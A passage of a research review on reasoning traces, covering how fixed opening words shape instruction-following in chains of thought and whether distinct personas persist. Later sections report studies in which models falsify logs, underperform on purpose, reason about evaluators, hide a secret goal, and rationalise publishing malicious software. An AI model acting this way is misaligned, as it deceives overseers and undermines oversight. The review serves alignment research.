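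Language looked like an exception. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the language it was told to use. The weakest model did so a little over 27% of the time, but 14 of the 52 language instructions asked for English, so a model that ignored the instructions and always reasoned in English would have scored about 27%.

A little fine-tuning makes models more likely to follow instructions about how to reason. When Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 238 traces that followed such instructions, its compliance rose from 11% to 27%, and it wrote in capitals 35% of the time when told to. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026, published by METR) fine-tuned four open models on 240 examples each and tested them on a different set of instructions. Average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. When told to put "meow" between words, the original gpt-oss-120b wrote about doing so but never started. The fine-tuned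 version did it but produced no coherent reasoning.

Nishimura-Gasparian takes the gain as a sign that fine-tuning brought out a latent ability rather than teaching a new skill. That seems likely for something as simple as capitals, which the models already use in answers. The inference is weaker for the rest, because compliance was still below 9%. Later training doesn't always make models less flexible. Nishimura-Gasparian also notes that OpenAI's models improved from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI seems unsure why.

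### A fixed first word

Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, looked for the point at which models go wrong. They used eight instructions:

- write in Spanish, in capitals, or in leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, as in "h3110"
- number every sentence, or begin or end every sentence with a marker such as "BEEP"
- avoid a given word, or avoid the first person

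Most of the scores give partial credit, which makes them hard to compare with OpenAI's percentages. For capitals, for example, the score is the share of letters that are capitals, so ordinary English gets about 0.03.

Two of the models almost always began their reasoning with "Okay". With no instruction about style, the word had a probability of 99.89% at the start of Qwen3-32B's traces and 99.52% at the start of Olmo 3.1 32B Think's, and "Alright" had nearly all the rest. Instructions to use capitals, leetspeak or Spanish, or to avoid a word, lowered the probability of "Okay" only to 99.40% for Qwen and 98.48% for Olmo, and part of the difference went to "Alright".

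The instructions had some effect on the models' predictions. For the four instructions that a first word can clearly break, such as writing in capitals, Van Deventer and colleagues measured the total probability of all the first words that would have complied. Each instruction raised this probability in both models, but the average stayed below 0.25%, and the models still began with "Okay" almost every time.

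At least 97.9% of the failed traces under these four instructions broke the rule with their first word. A model that ignored the instruction throughout would also break it at the first word, so this doesn't show that the opening caused the failure. To test whether the opening matters, researchers have to change it.

### Changing the opening

Van Deventer and colleagues first gave the model the opening tokens of a trace that followed the instruction, let it continue, and scored only what it added. A single token was often enough. In Qwen3-32B, it raised the score for Spanish from 0.04 to 0.88, for leetspeak from 0.02 to 0.87, and for numbered sentences from 0.00 to 0.79. The score for capitals rose only to 0.19 with one token, but reached 0.98 with 64.

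A language model tends to continue a text in the style in which it starts, so this result is not very surprising. It does show that the model can keep up another style while working on a problem. Compliance was higher when the prompt included the instruction, so the instruction helped beyond the effect of the supplied words.

The second test let the model choose its own opening. Van Deventer and colleagues barred "Okay" and "Alright" as the first word, then let the model write freely. Barring the two words raises the probabilities of the remaining words in proportion. For example, if a Spanish word has a 0.08% probability and all the other permitted words together have another 0.08%, the Spanish word's probability rises to 50%.

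Average compliance rose from 0.078 to 0.254 in Qwen3-32B and from 0.029 to 0.225 in Olmo 3.1. When the prompt also included a worked example in the required style, compliance reached 0.490 and 0.374. With examples but no ban, the averages were about 0.26 and 0.06. The table shows how much the results varied between instructions.

| Instruction | Qwen3-32B, instruction only | Qwen3-32B, opening barred | Qwen3-32B, barred, with example | Olmo 3.1, instruction only | Olmo 3.1, opening barred | Olmo 3.1, barred, with example |
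|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Capitals | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Leetspeak | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Numbered sentences | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| No first person | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Avoid a given word | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Olmo 3.1 went from almost no Spanish to mostly Spanish, even though nobody changed its weights or supplied a Spanish word. This is good evidence that the model could already reason in Spanish and that the fixed opening was preventing it. Capitals and leetspeak often needed the example as well, perhaps because a model is less likely to pick a suitable first word for those styles unaided.

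The opening doesn't explain every failure. Qwen3-32B never learned from the example to number its sentences, even with "Okay" barred, although it did so readily when given the first token. The opening hardly affected whether a model avoided a given word. Even starting the trace with 64 suitable tokens raised Qwen3-32B's score for that instruction only from 0.25 to 0.32, which makes sense because a model can break the rule anywhere in the trace.

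We also don't know whether the models reasoned as well in the new styles. Van Deventer and colleagues scored compliance separately from whether the answer was correct, and over 90% of their questions came from two fairly easy sets, on common sense and school science. A model might reason in Spanish on those questions but return to English on a hard problem.

### More flexible models

GLM-5.2, a much larger Chinese model, has a less fixed opening. It began 77.7% of its traces with "The question" without a style instruction, but only 30.0% with one. Its average compliance was already 50.0% with the instruction alone, and rose to 64.4% when the conversation included an earlier exchange in the required style. Van Deventer and colleagues couldn't run the ban on GLM-5.2 because the service they used to access it doesn't allow one.

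Supplying a first token sometimes made GLM-5.2 worse. Its score for numbered sentences fell from 0.77 with the instruction alone to 0.05 with one supplied token. If a fixed opening had been holding the model back, the token should have helped.

Van Deventer and colleagues also tested twelve models with instructions alone, and several did well on some styles. Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.96 for Spanish, compared with 0.02 for the older and slightly larger Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.82 for capitals. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't necessarily make its trace style rigid, though the developers' training recipes differ in too many ways to show what made these models more flexible.

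The same two models never managed to avoid a given word. Among the twelve models, those that followed one instruction to add something or change the style tended to follow the other instructions of that kind, with an average rank correlation of 0.61. The average correlation between those instructions and the two that forbid something was −0.29. These figures suggest that flexibility in style isn't a single ability, though twelve models are too few to put much weight on them.

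### Why one word has such a large effect

The first word of a trace can influence what the model writes much later in it. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the two Liu teams cited earlier, studied three small models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. Their traces mostly open with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and those that open with "Okay" or "Alright" run longer.

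Liu and colleagues replaced only the first word of a trace, kept the next 199 tokens unchanged, and let the model continue. On school arithmetic, the smallest model wrote another 1,461 tokens on average when the trace kept its original "Okay" or "Alright", but only 419 when "To" replaced it. In traces that had begun with "To" or "First", switching to "Okay" raised the remaining length from 48 tokens to 510. Accuracy changed by less than three percentage points in both cases. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the switch to "Okay" had a much smaller effect, raising the remaining length only from 43 tokens to 75.

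Attention is the mechanism that lets a model use any earlier token when it predicts the next one. Liu and colleagues found that a tenth of the positions in a trace accounted for 69–82% of the first word's effect on later predictions. When they blocked attention to the first word at the most sensitive positions, the difference in length between traces opening with "First" and "Okay" shrank by 51–96%. So part of the first word's effect comes from attention to it at a few later positions.

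Some models can be made to reason as they do in thinking mode by starting the text with "Okay", without the usual tags. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. With thinking turned off, it solved 83.2% of the problems and wrote "wait" about 2,100 times. In thinking mode, it solved 94.6% and wrote "wait" about 81,000 times. When the text began with "Okay" but had no thinking tag, the results were almost the same as in thinking mode: it solved 94.1% and wrote "wait" about 80,000 times. They didn't try other first words in this comparison, so those might work too.

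The opening word seems arbitrary. Yang and colleagues found that in a model whose training traces began with "We need", later tokens attended most to "We" instead of "Okay".

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* by changing the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of that data and repeated the mid-training. When made to begin its response with "Chicken", the resulting model solved 37.2% of the MATH-500 problems, about as many as with "Okay". A model trained on the unedited data solved 2.4% with the same opening.

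The model also works through problems differently depending on the opening. In 2,000 responses per opening from the Olmo 3 base model, phrases that signal checking appeared in 97% of those that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To". The model's internal state after "Okay" resembled its state on reasoning traces from the training data, while its state after "To" was closer to its state on textbook-style mathematics. "Okay" thus works as a cue for one kind of document, as expected if the voice is a register.

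### What training does to the opening

Reinforcement learning can make a cue of this kind much more common. Wang and colleagues found that zero-RL raised the probability of Olmo 3's best opening, a full stop and blank line followed by "Okay", from 0.14 to 0.65. In Qwen3-14B, the probability of "Alright," rose from 0.04 to 0.58. They also found that, given the same preceding text, the models' predictions before and after this training differed most at the first two tokens and only slightly after that. When the Olmo 3 base model continued from openings the trained model had written, it became about as accurate as the trained model.

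In these runs, reinforcement learning mostly selected a way of starting that already led to careful reasoning. The loss of entropy described earlier may therefore be concentrated in the opening, at least for models trained this way. Small differences after the opening can still add up over thousands of tokens, and Kou and colleagues found that Olmo 3's use of "wait" changed a good deal during its long zero-RL run.

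The opening is far more fixed in Olmo 3.1 Think (99.52%) than in the model Wang and colleagues measured after zero-RL (0.65). Olmo 3.1 Think learned from other models' traces before reinforcement learning, and imitating thousands of traces that begin with "Okay" would readily teach it to open with that word. The two models also differ in size and prompt format, so comparing them can't show how much each training stage contributed.

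Olmo 3's zero-RL version increasingly opened its reasoning the same way, which could explain its tenfold fall in compliance. However, none of these studies barred the opening in that model to see whether compliance recovered.

Wang and colleagues' results also have a limited range. They found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and the two models whose training data they edited had both seen many synthetic traces during pretraining or mid-training. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph nearly doubled the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy, but inserting it in later paragraphs lowered it. A model that has already started in one manner may not switch easily.

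### When another language is harder

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) finds that a prompt instruction may not be enough to make a model reason in another language, but that starting the trace with a short sentence in that language reliably sets the language for the rest. This is evidence that the opening matters, though a fixed opening is probably not the only reason that models reason in English when told to use another language.

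*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) favours a different explanation for languages with little training data. It argues that models can't sustain a long chain of reasoning in these languages, since they do follow the instruction in their answers. It also cites earlier work in which forcing a model to reason in the requested language lowered accuracy, most of all in these languages. Both explanations can be right. Spanish is common in training data, and one Spanish token was enough for Qwen3-32B, but the same method could leave a model reasoning badly in Yoruba.

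### Style without character

A model that numbers its sentences or writes "Espera" instead of "Wait" may still restate the problem, doubt itself and recheck its result exactly as before. Van Deventer and colleagues counted capitals, digits and markers, and had a language model judge how much of the text was Spanish. None of these measures would detect a change in the model's aims or traits.

The questions wouldn't have revealed a change of persona either, because they had correct answers that any persona should give. The instruction to avoid the first person comes closest to changing how the writer sounds, but cautious and reckless writers can both leave out "I".

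The difference between opening with "Okay" and opening with "To" is more substantial, because it affects whether a model checks its work. Even so, the two openings could come from one character in two situations or from different characters.

According to SourcePulse's *deepseek_v4_rolepaly_instruct*, a third-party summary of a user guide, an instruction in the first message can make DeepSeek V4 write its trace as a character's inner monologue. If this works as described, the trace can sound like someone else, but showing whether a different character is making the decisions would require a persona test.

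## Do distinct personas survive in reasoning models?

Reasoning models can still write as distinct characters, at least when fine-tuning or a supplied opening line brings one out. Researchers have also found several "voices" in ordinary traces, but these look more like stages of problem solving than characters with their own aims. The studies measured how varied the voices are and whether they help solve problems, but didn't test whether different voices would make different choices.

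### Voices within a trace

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that reinforcement learning leads a model to simulate a debate among perspectives with different personalities and expertise. They collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems. For comparison, they used four models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, including DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model.

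Kim and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check each trace for four signs of conversation: questions followed by answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliations. After adjusting for the problem and trace length, they found that R1's traces were 34 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain repeated questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain repeated shifts of perspective. QwQ differed even more from its comparison model.

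These definitions cover much of the familiar voice. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives, and "What if...? Then..." counts as a question and answer. A model that habitually rechecks its work will therefore seem to be debating, whether or not the trace represents more than one party.

The judge also estimated how many perspectives each trace contained and assigned every passage to one of them. It described each perspective's expertise and filled in a short personality questionnaire for it. In one task, R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". The judge found seven perspectives in its trace, including one that proposed new wordings and one that objected when a wording added an idea missing from the original. In V3's trace, it found only one perspective, a generalist.

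Kim and colleagues measured the diversity of a trait as its standard deviation across the perspectives in a trace. A trace whose two perspectives score 2 and 4 for agreeableness has a diversity of 1, and a trace with a single perspective has a diversity of 0. R1's perspectives differed more than V3's in neuroticism and agreeableness, but less in conscientiousness. A single diligent writer who alternates between calculating and doubting might also produce this pattern, because "I'm not sure" sounds anxious and "No, that's wrong" sounds disagreeable whoever writes them.

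To check the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It attributed 82% of the tokens to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how often the judge finds several speakers in a text by one person. Recordings of people solving problems aloud on their own would be a better check.

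Kim and colleagues also looked for the voices in a model's activations. They fed finished traces from R1, V3 and two Llama models into Llama-3.1-8B and analyzed its activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. R1's traces activated a wider range of personality-related and expertise-related features than the other models' traces did. Because these features came from Llama-3.1-8B reading the traces, the result describes the text R1 wrote, not what R1 computed while writing it. A novel by one author would probably activate many personality features too.

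The categories were also broad. For a related experiment, a language model sorted the 32,768 features of a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. It classed 5,455 as related to personality and 15,436, almost half, as related to expertise. The expertise group included features for programming terms and financial concepts, so a text can score highly just by covering many topics.

Kim and colleagues don't claim to know whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion, and their measurements fit either description.

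### Does dialogue improve reasoning?

In that related experiment, Kim and colleagues steered the fine-tuned Llama model by adding a chosen direction to its activations as it wrote. They picked a feature that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation in conversation, such as "Oh!". Strengthening this feature raised the model's accuracy on the Countdown number puzzle from 27.1% to 54.8%, while steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 23.8%.

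The steered model asked more questions and shifted perspective more often, but it also checked its results more. To test whether any conversational feature would help, Kim and colleagues tried 300 chosen at random, along with 300 random features unrelated to conversation. The conversational features did better by about 4 percentage points on average, far less than the 28-point gain from the surprise feature. So most of that gain seems to come from something more specific than conversation, perhaps the extra checking.

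They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown by reinforcement learning, with 90% of the reward for a correct answer and 10% for the right format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% in 250 steps. Questions and conflicts became more common, although neither was rewarded directly. Shifts of perspective peaked at about step 160, and reconciliation hardly increased. By step 120, one trace included "Again no luck" and referred to "we", and the judge identified two personas in it. But "we" is common in mathematical writing, and R1-Zero also used it often.

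In the last experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model before reinforcement learning, some on solutions written as dialogues and others on solutions written as monologues. Another Qwen model wrote both sets, with correct answers to the same 600 problems. Each dialogue began by introducing two to four characters, such as an extrovert mathematician and an analytical engineer, who took turns and finally agreed on an answer.

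| Model | Step of reinforcement learning | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40 | about 38% | about 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | about 18% |

The dialogues clearly gave better results, though a Qwen model without fine-tuning eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues. It's harder to tell whether having several characters caused the improvement. In the example Kim and colleagues print, the task is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. The characters first subtract 25 from 30 and multiply by 4, which gives 20. They recalculate and arrive at (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The monologue on the same problem reaches this solution on the first attempt and then checks it.

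If the rest of the data resemble these examples, the dialogues also taught the models to recover from a failed attempt. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* had already found that the same Llama model benefits from training on text that has backtracking but no characters. A fairer comparison would use monologues with the same failed attempts as the dialogues.

### Characters or stages?

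*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* gives each stage of problem solving a persona. The eight personas are an interpreter (who reads the problem), an analyst, a planner, a solver, an explorer, a verifier, a monitor (who tracks progress), and an arbiter (who commits to an answer). The researchers say these names describe patterns of activation and don't imply separate agents.

To find the pattern for the planner, they told a model to "Respond like a strategic planner", then told it not to plan or outline. The difference between its average activations under the two instructions is a persona vector. For reasoning models, the averages covered only the answers. At each token of a trace, they then measured how far the model's activations a pointed along the vector v:

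s = ⟨v, a⟩ / ‖v‖.

The interpreter's score was highest at the start of a trace and the arbiter's at the end, with the explorer and solver active in between. One person working alone would go through the same sequence.

The eight vectors also overlapped a good deal. The researchers measured this with the effective rank,

r = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …),

where each p is the share of the variation that lies along one independent direction. Eight equally important directions would give a rank of 8. Shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1 / 0.54, or about 1.85, which is the value for one of the four models, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. The highest was 3.74. Some of the overlap may come from using the same prompt template for every persona.

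The persona labels added little information. Another model labelled each paragraph of a trace with one of the personas. The activation scores matched that model's labels better than a fixed ranking by frequency did in only two of the four models tested. The scores helped predict whether an answer would be correct, but projections onto random directions predicted this about as well.

The researchers then steered each model towards or away from particular personas in the paragraphs where this seemed most likely to help. The table gives accuracy on 504 academic questions.

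| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.4% | 48.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0% | 38.5% |

The first two gains amount to only about 4 and 11 questions. The researchers report no significance estimates and advise caution about the smaller gains. They also didn't steer with random directions for comparison. Even a real gain might arise simply because steering R1-Distill-Qwen-14B towards the arbiter made it stop once it had committed to an answer, before it reached the 3,072-token limit on responses.

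With steering, Phi-4-reasoning answered about 73 fewer questions correctly, far too large a drop to attribute to chance. The steering may have damaged its fluency or introduced a persona at the wrong moment. The researchers had also chosen the steering strength using a different set of personas, so it may not have suited these eight.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) tracked similar directions through Qwen3-8B's traces on science and mathematics problems. Correct and incorrect traces began with similar levels of uncertainty, but the correct ones became sharply more confident near the end, while the incorrect ones remained uncertain. Likewise, in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the best predictor of a wrong answer was a monitor that was still active at the last token. These patterns are more easily explained by an unsolved problem than by a different character, because a single character that was stuck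 would also stay uncertain.

If the critical verifier in a chemistry trace is a character, it should also differ from the creative voice outside the task, for example in how it handles a moral dilemma or a rude customer. A stage of the reasoning should appear when there is something to check and show no preferences beyond getting the work right. The voices in these studies all seem to serve the same goal, a correct answer or a better sentence. This is compatible with the single-policy account, because one set of dispositions can include both proposing and criticising ideas.

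### Reasoning in a role

Role-play is a more direct test, because the prompt tells the model who to be. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) compared 17 models on six benchmarks, with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning first tended to make role-play worse on four benchmarks and improved it on the other two. A closer look at Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggested that role-play got worse because the model had to divide its attention between reasoning and acting, and because its language became more structured and formal.

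*Thinking in Character* tried to correct the same drift in reasoning models' traces by training models to reason rigorously when a character analyses something and more vividly when the character reminisces.

Other researchers just ask for an inner monologue. A prompt in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) tells the model to think in the first person, "not as an outside explainer", presumably because the researchers expected it to analyse the character from outside otherwise. The prompt also divides the character's thoughts into three sections in a fixed order, starting with the scene and the other speaker's intentions, so a hot-headed character thinks in the same format as a calm one.

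When a model's reasoning trace doesn't mention its assigned role, the model can lose that role in conversation with another model. *Echoing* (2025) studied this loss of identity, as when a customer's agent starts to sound like a seller. The agents' traces rarely contained a reminder such as "As a customer agent, I should focus on...", and often seemed to justify decisions the model had already made.

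This suggests that an assigned persona can be fragile, but it isn't good evidence for the single-policy account. If the conversation can turn a customer into a seller, the model's behavior depends heavily on the preceding text. The model's failure to mention its role also doesn't prove that the role had no influence, since a customer can drive a hard bargain without first writing "I am a customer."

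A very different character can also appear in a trace when someone else writes the opening. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the first line of its reasoning, which was about not revealing a secret goal. The model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips, a cliché of stories about AI takeover, and planned how to hide it before giving an ordinary, helpful answer.

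They think it extremely implausible that Claude's later training would have encouraged this goal, so the model probably took it from such stories. The case shows that the model could still voice another character in its reasoning, and that nobody could have detected that character from the answer. But it's weak evidence about how the model would act, because the supplied line nearly required a secret goal and the model had no opportunity to act on it.

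### A bad character, and bad actions without one

Two OpenAI studies seem to conflict on whether a misaligned model reasons as a misaligned character. The first, from 2025, was on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. It found a "bad boy persona" in reasoning traces.

According to Marks and colleagues, the same study found features inside GPT-4o that became more active in the misaligned versions. Strengthening one of these, the "toxic persona" feature, made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the persona was probably available before the fine-tuning. Training would make use of it, according to *Where is the Mind?*, because shifting the whole persona reduces the training error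 faster than learning the narrow behaviour on its own.

The second is the March 2026 study in which OpenAI traced the drift in o3's vocabulary. The researchers found no misaligned persona during o3's reinforcement learning on capabilities, and no misaligned behaviour or reasoning on some standard tests for emergent misalignment. Yet o3 often took misaligned actions in several other scenarios. Late in this training, it falsified a log 95.2% of the time in a scenario that strongly pushed it to do so. Its traces discussed graders and oversight but didn't make clear why it acted as it did.

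The two findings are compatible because the training was very different. Fine-tuning on harmful answers gives a model examples of what a bad character would write. The part of o3's training that OpenAI studied rewarded success at tasks, and o3 rarely succeeded by cheating, so little in that training would have suggested a bad character.

The single-policy account easily explains the o3 result. Training could have strengthened a general tendency to work out what gets rewarded, which would show up in many situations without any change of character. The toxic persona feature is harder for this account to explain, since it suggests that the model could still take on another character. But the feature was found in GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, so it may not show what is left after heavy reinforcement learning.

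On the shared-register account, the bad boy is a separate character that happened to identify itself, and other characters could take harmful actions while writing in the usual neutral style. This fits both findings, but the o3 study doesn't test it, because OpenAI varied the scenarios and incentives, not the persona. As training went on, o3 reasoned more about being evaluated when a high score would block its deployment, but not when a low score would. A single policy could respond to incentives in the same way.

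In *RL creates split personas*, Betley offers another reason why a trace might contain no villain. A well-behaved model is very unlikely to write "I'm going to do the bad thing now", so that sentence almost never appears in training to be rewarded. The model is much more likely to find an excuse. Betley cites a case reported by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be a real attack. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the issuers of the security certificates.

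If he is right, a trace can keep the tone of a decent character while the model's conduct gets worse. He expects a stronger good persona to produce more of this reasoning, which makes the explanation less convincing for o3, since the version OpenAI studied had not yet had any safety training. He is only about 30% confident that talk about graders serves as this kind of excuse. One commenter reports that models often answer honestly when asked, even while cheating, whether they are doing what they should. This is anecdotal, and the question may bring back a different persona, or the same one may be responding to a challenge.

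### Training on answers also changes traces

The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training a model to answer differently generally changes how it reasons too. Suppose a model's log-odds of writing "Hmm" are the sum of a part shared by traces and answers and a part specific to each. Training the answers can then change the traces through the shared part.

| | Shared part | Specific part | Probability of "Hmm" |
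|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, before training | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Answer, before training | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| Trace, after training | −1 | 0 | 27% |
| Answer, after training | −1 | −2 | 5% |

Training penalised "Hmm" only in answers. It lowered the shared part and the answer's own part by 1 each, and the drop in the shared part nearly halved the word's frequency in traces. A real model has far more weights and can learn to treat traces and answers separately, so the effect could be much smaller.

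Reinforcement learning has a more direct effect if every token of a response gets the same advantage, as in plain GRPO. Suppose a trace that mentions cheating sometimes leads to an answer that also mentions it, and a grader who sees only the answer gives that answer a low score. Training then makes the whole response less likely, including the mention of cheating in the trace. Betley notes in a footnote that misaligned statements may disappear from traces this way. A developer could therefore make a model's reasoning sound more respectable without grading the reasoning itself.

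OpenAI's figures for o3 show how much reasoning and conduct can change between the late stage of capabilities training and release.

| Scenario | Traces that discuss graders or oversight | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In both scenarios, the reasoning and the actions moved in the same direction. This doesn't isolate the effect of training on answers, because o3's safety training included fine-tuning on traces. OpenAI also can't yet tell whether the model in the first scenario came to act well for good reasons or just stopped writing about graders. To isolate the effect of training on answers, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on answers alone, leaving the trace tokens out of the update, and check how its traces changed.

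A trace and its answer can contradict each other even though the same weights produce both. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model confirmed in its trace that this was correct, but began its answer by saying that it wasn't. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. So a persona in the answer may have habits that don't appear in the trace, and vice versa.

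### More reinforcement learning

Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short companion to the essay by Marks and colleagues, expresses confidence that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confidence that the account will hold for future models.

Marks and colleagues suggest that distinct personas might survive in reasoning models partly because later training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has. They expect this to become less true as models get more reinforcement learning, and the evidence is already mixed. Models struggled to learn ciphers that were uncommon in their pretraining data, but small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities. Programs that started from random weights and saw no human games have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed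 behaviour without any persona.

The other reason is that a model can easily do well in training by adapting a character it can already simulate, which is probably simpler than learning to pursue goals from scratch. This would apply less to a model trained to run hundreds of factories from sensor readings, because no character in its pretraining data does anything similar.

They helped develop the account, and their informal impression is that it predicted assistants' behaviour no worse during 2025, even though developers greatly increased post-training that year. They also warn that researchers may recognise representations kept from pretraining more easily than those a model learned later. If so, researchers could still find familiar persona directions in a model that increasingly relied on something else.

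Comparing versions of one model would be more informative. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a method that could help. It extracts vectors for 53 traits from open-weight models, then records how strongly each trait appears as steering increases, and the effect of steering two traits at once. Repeating this procedure before and after reinforcement learning could show whether some characters had become harder to bring out. It would have to cover choices as well as wording, and examine traces separately from answers, because a model might keep a character in its answers but lose it from its reasoning.
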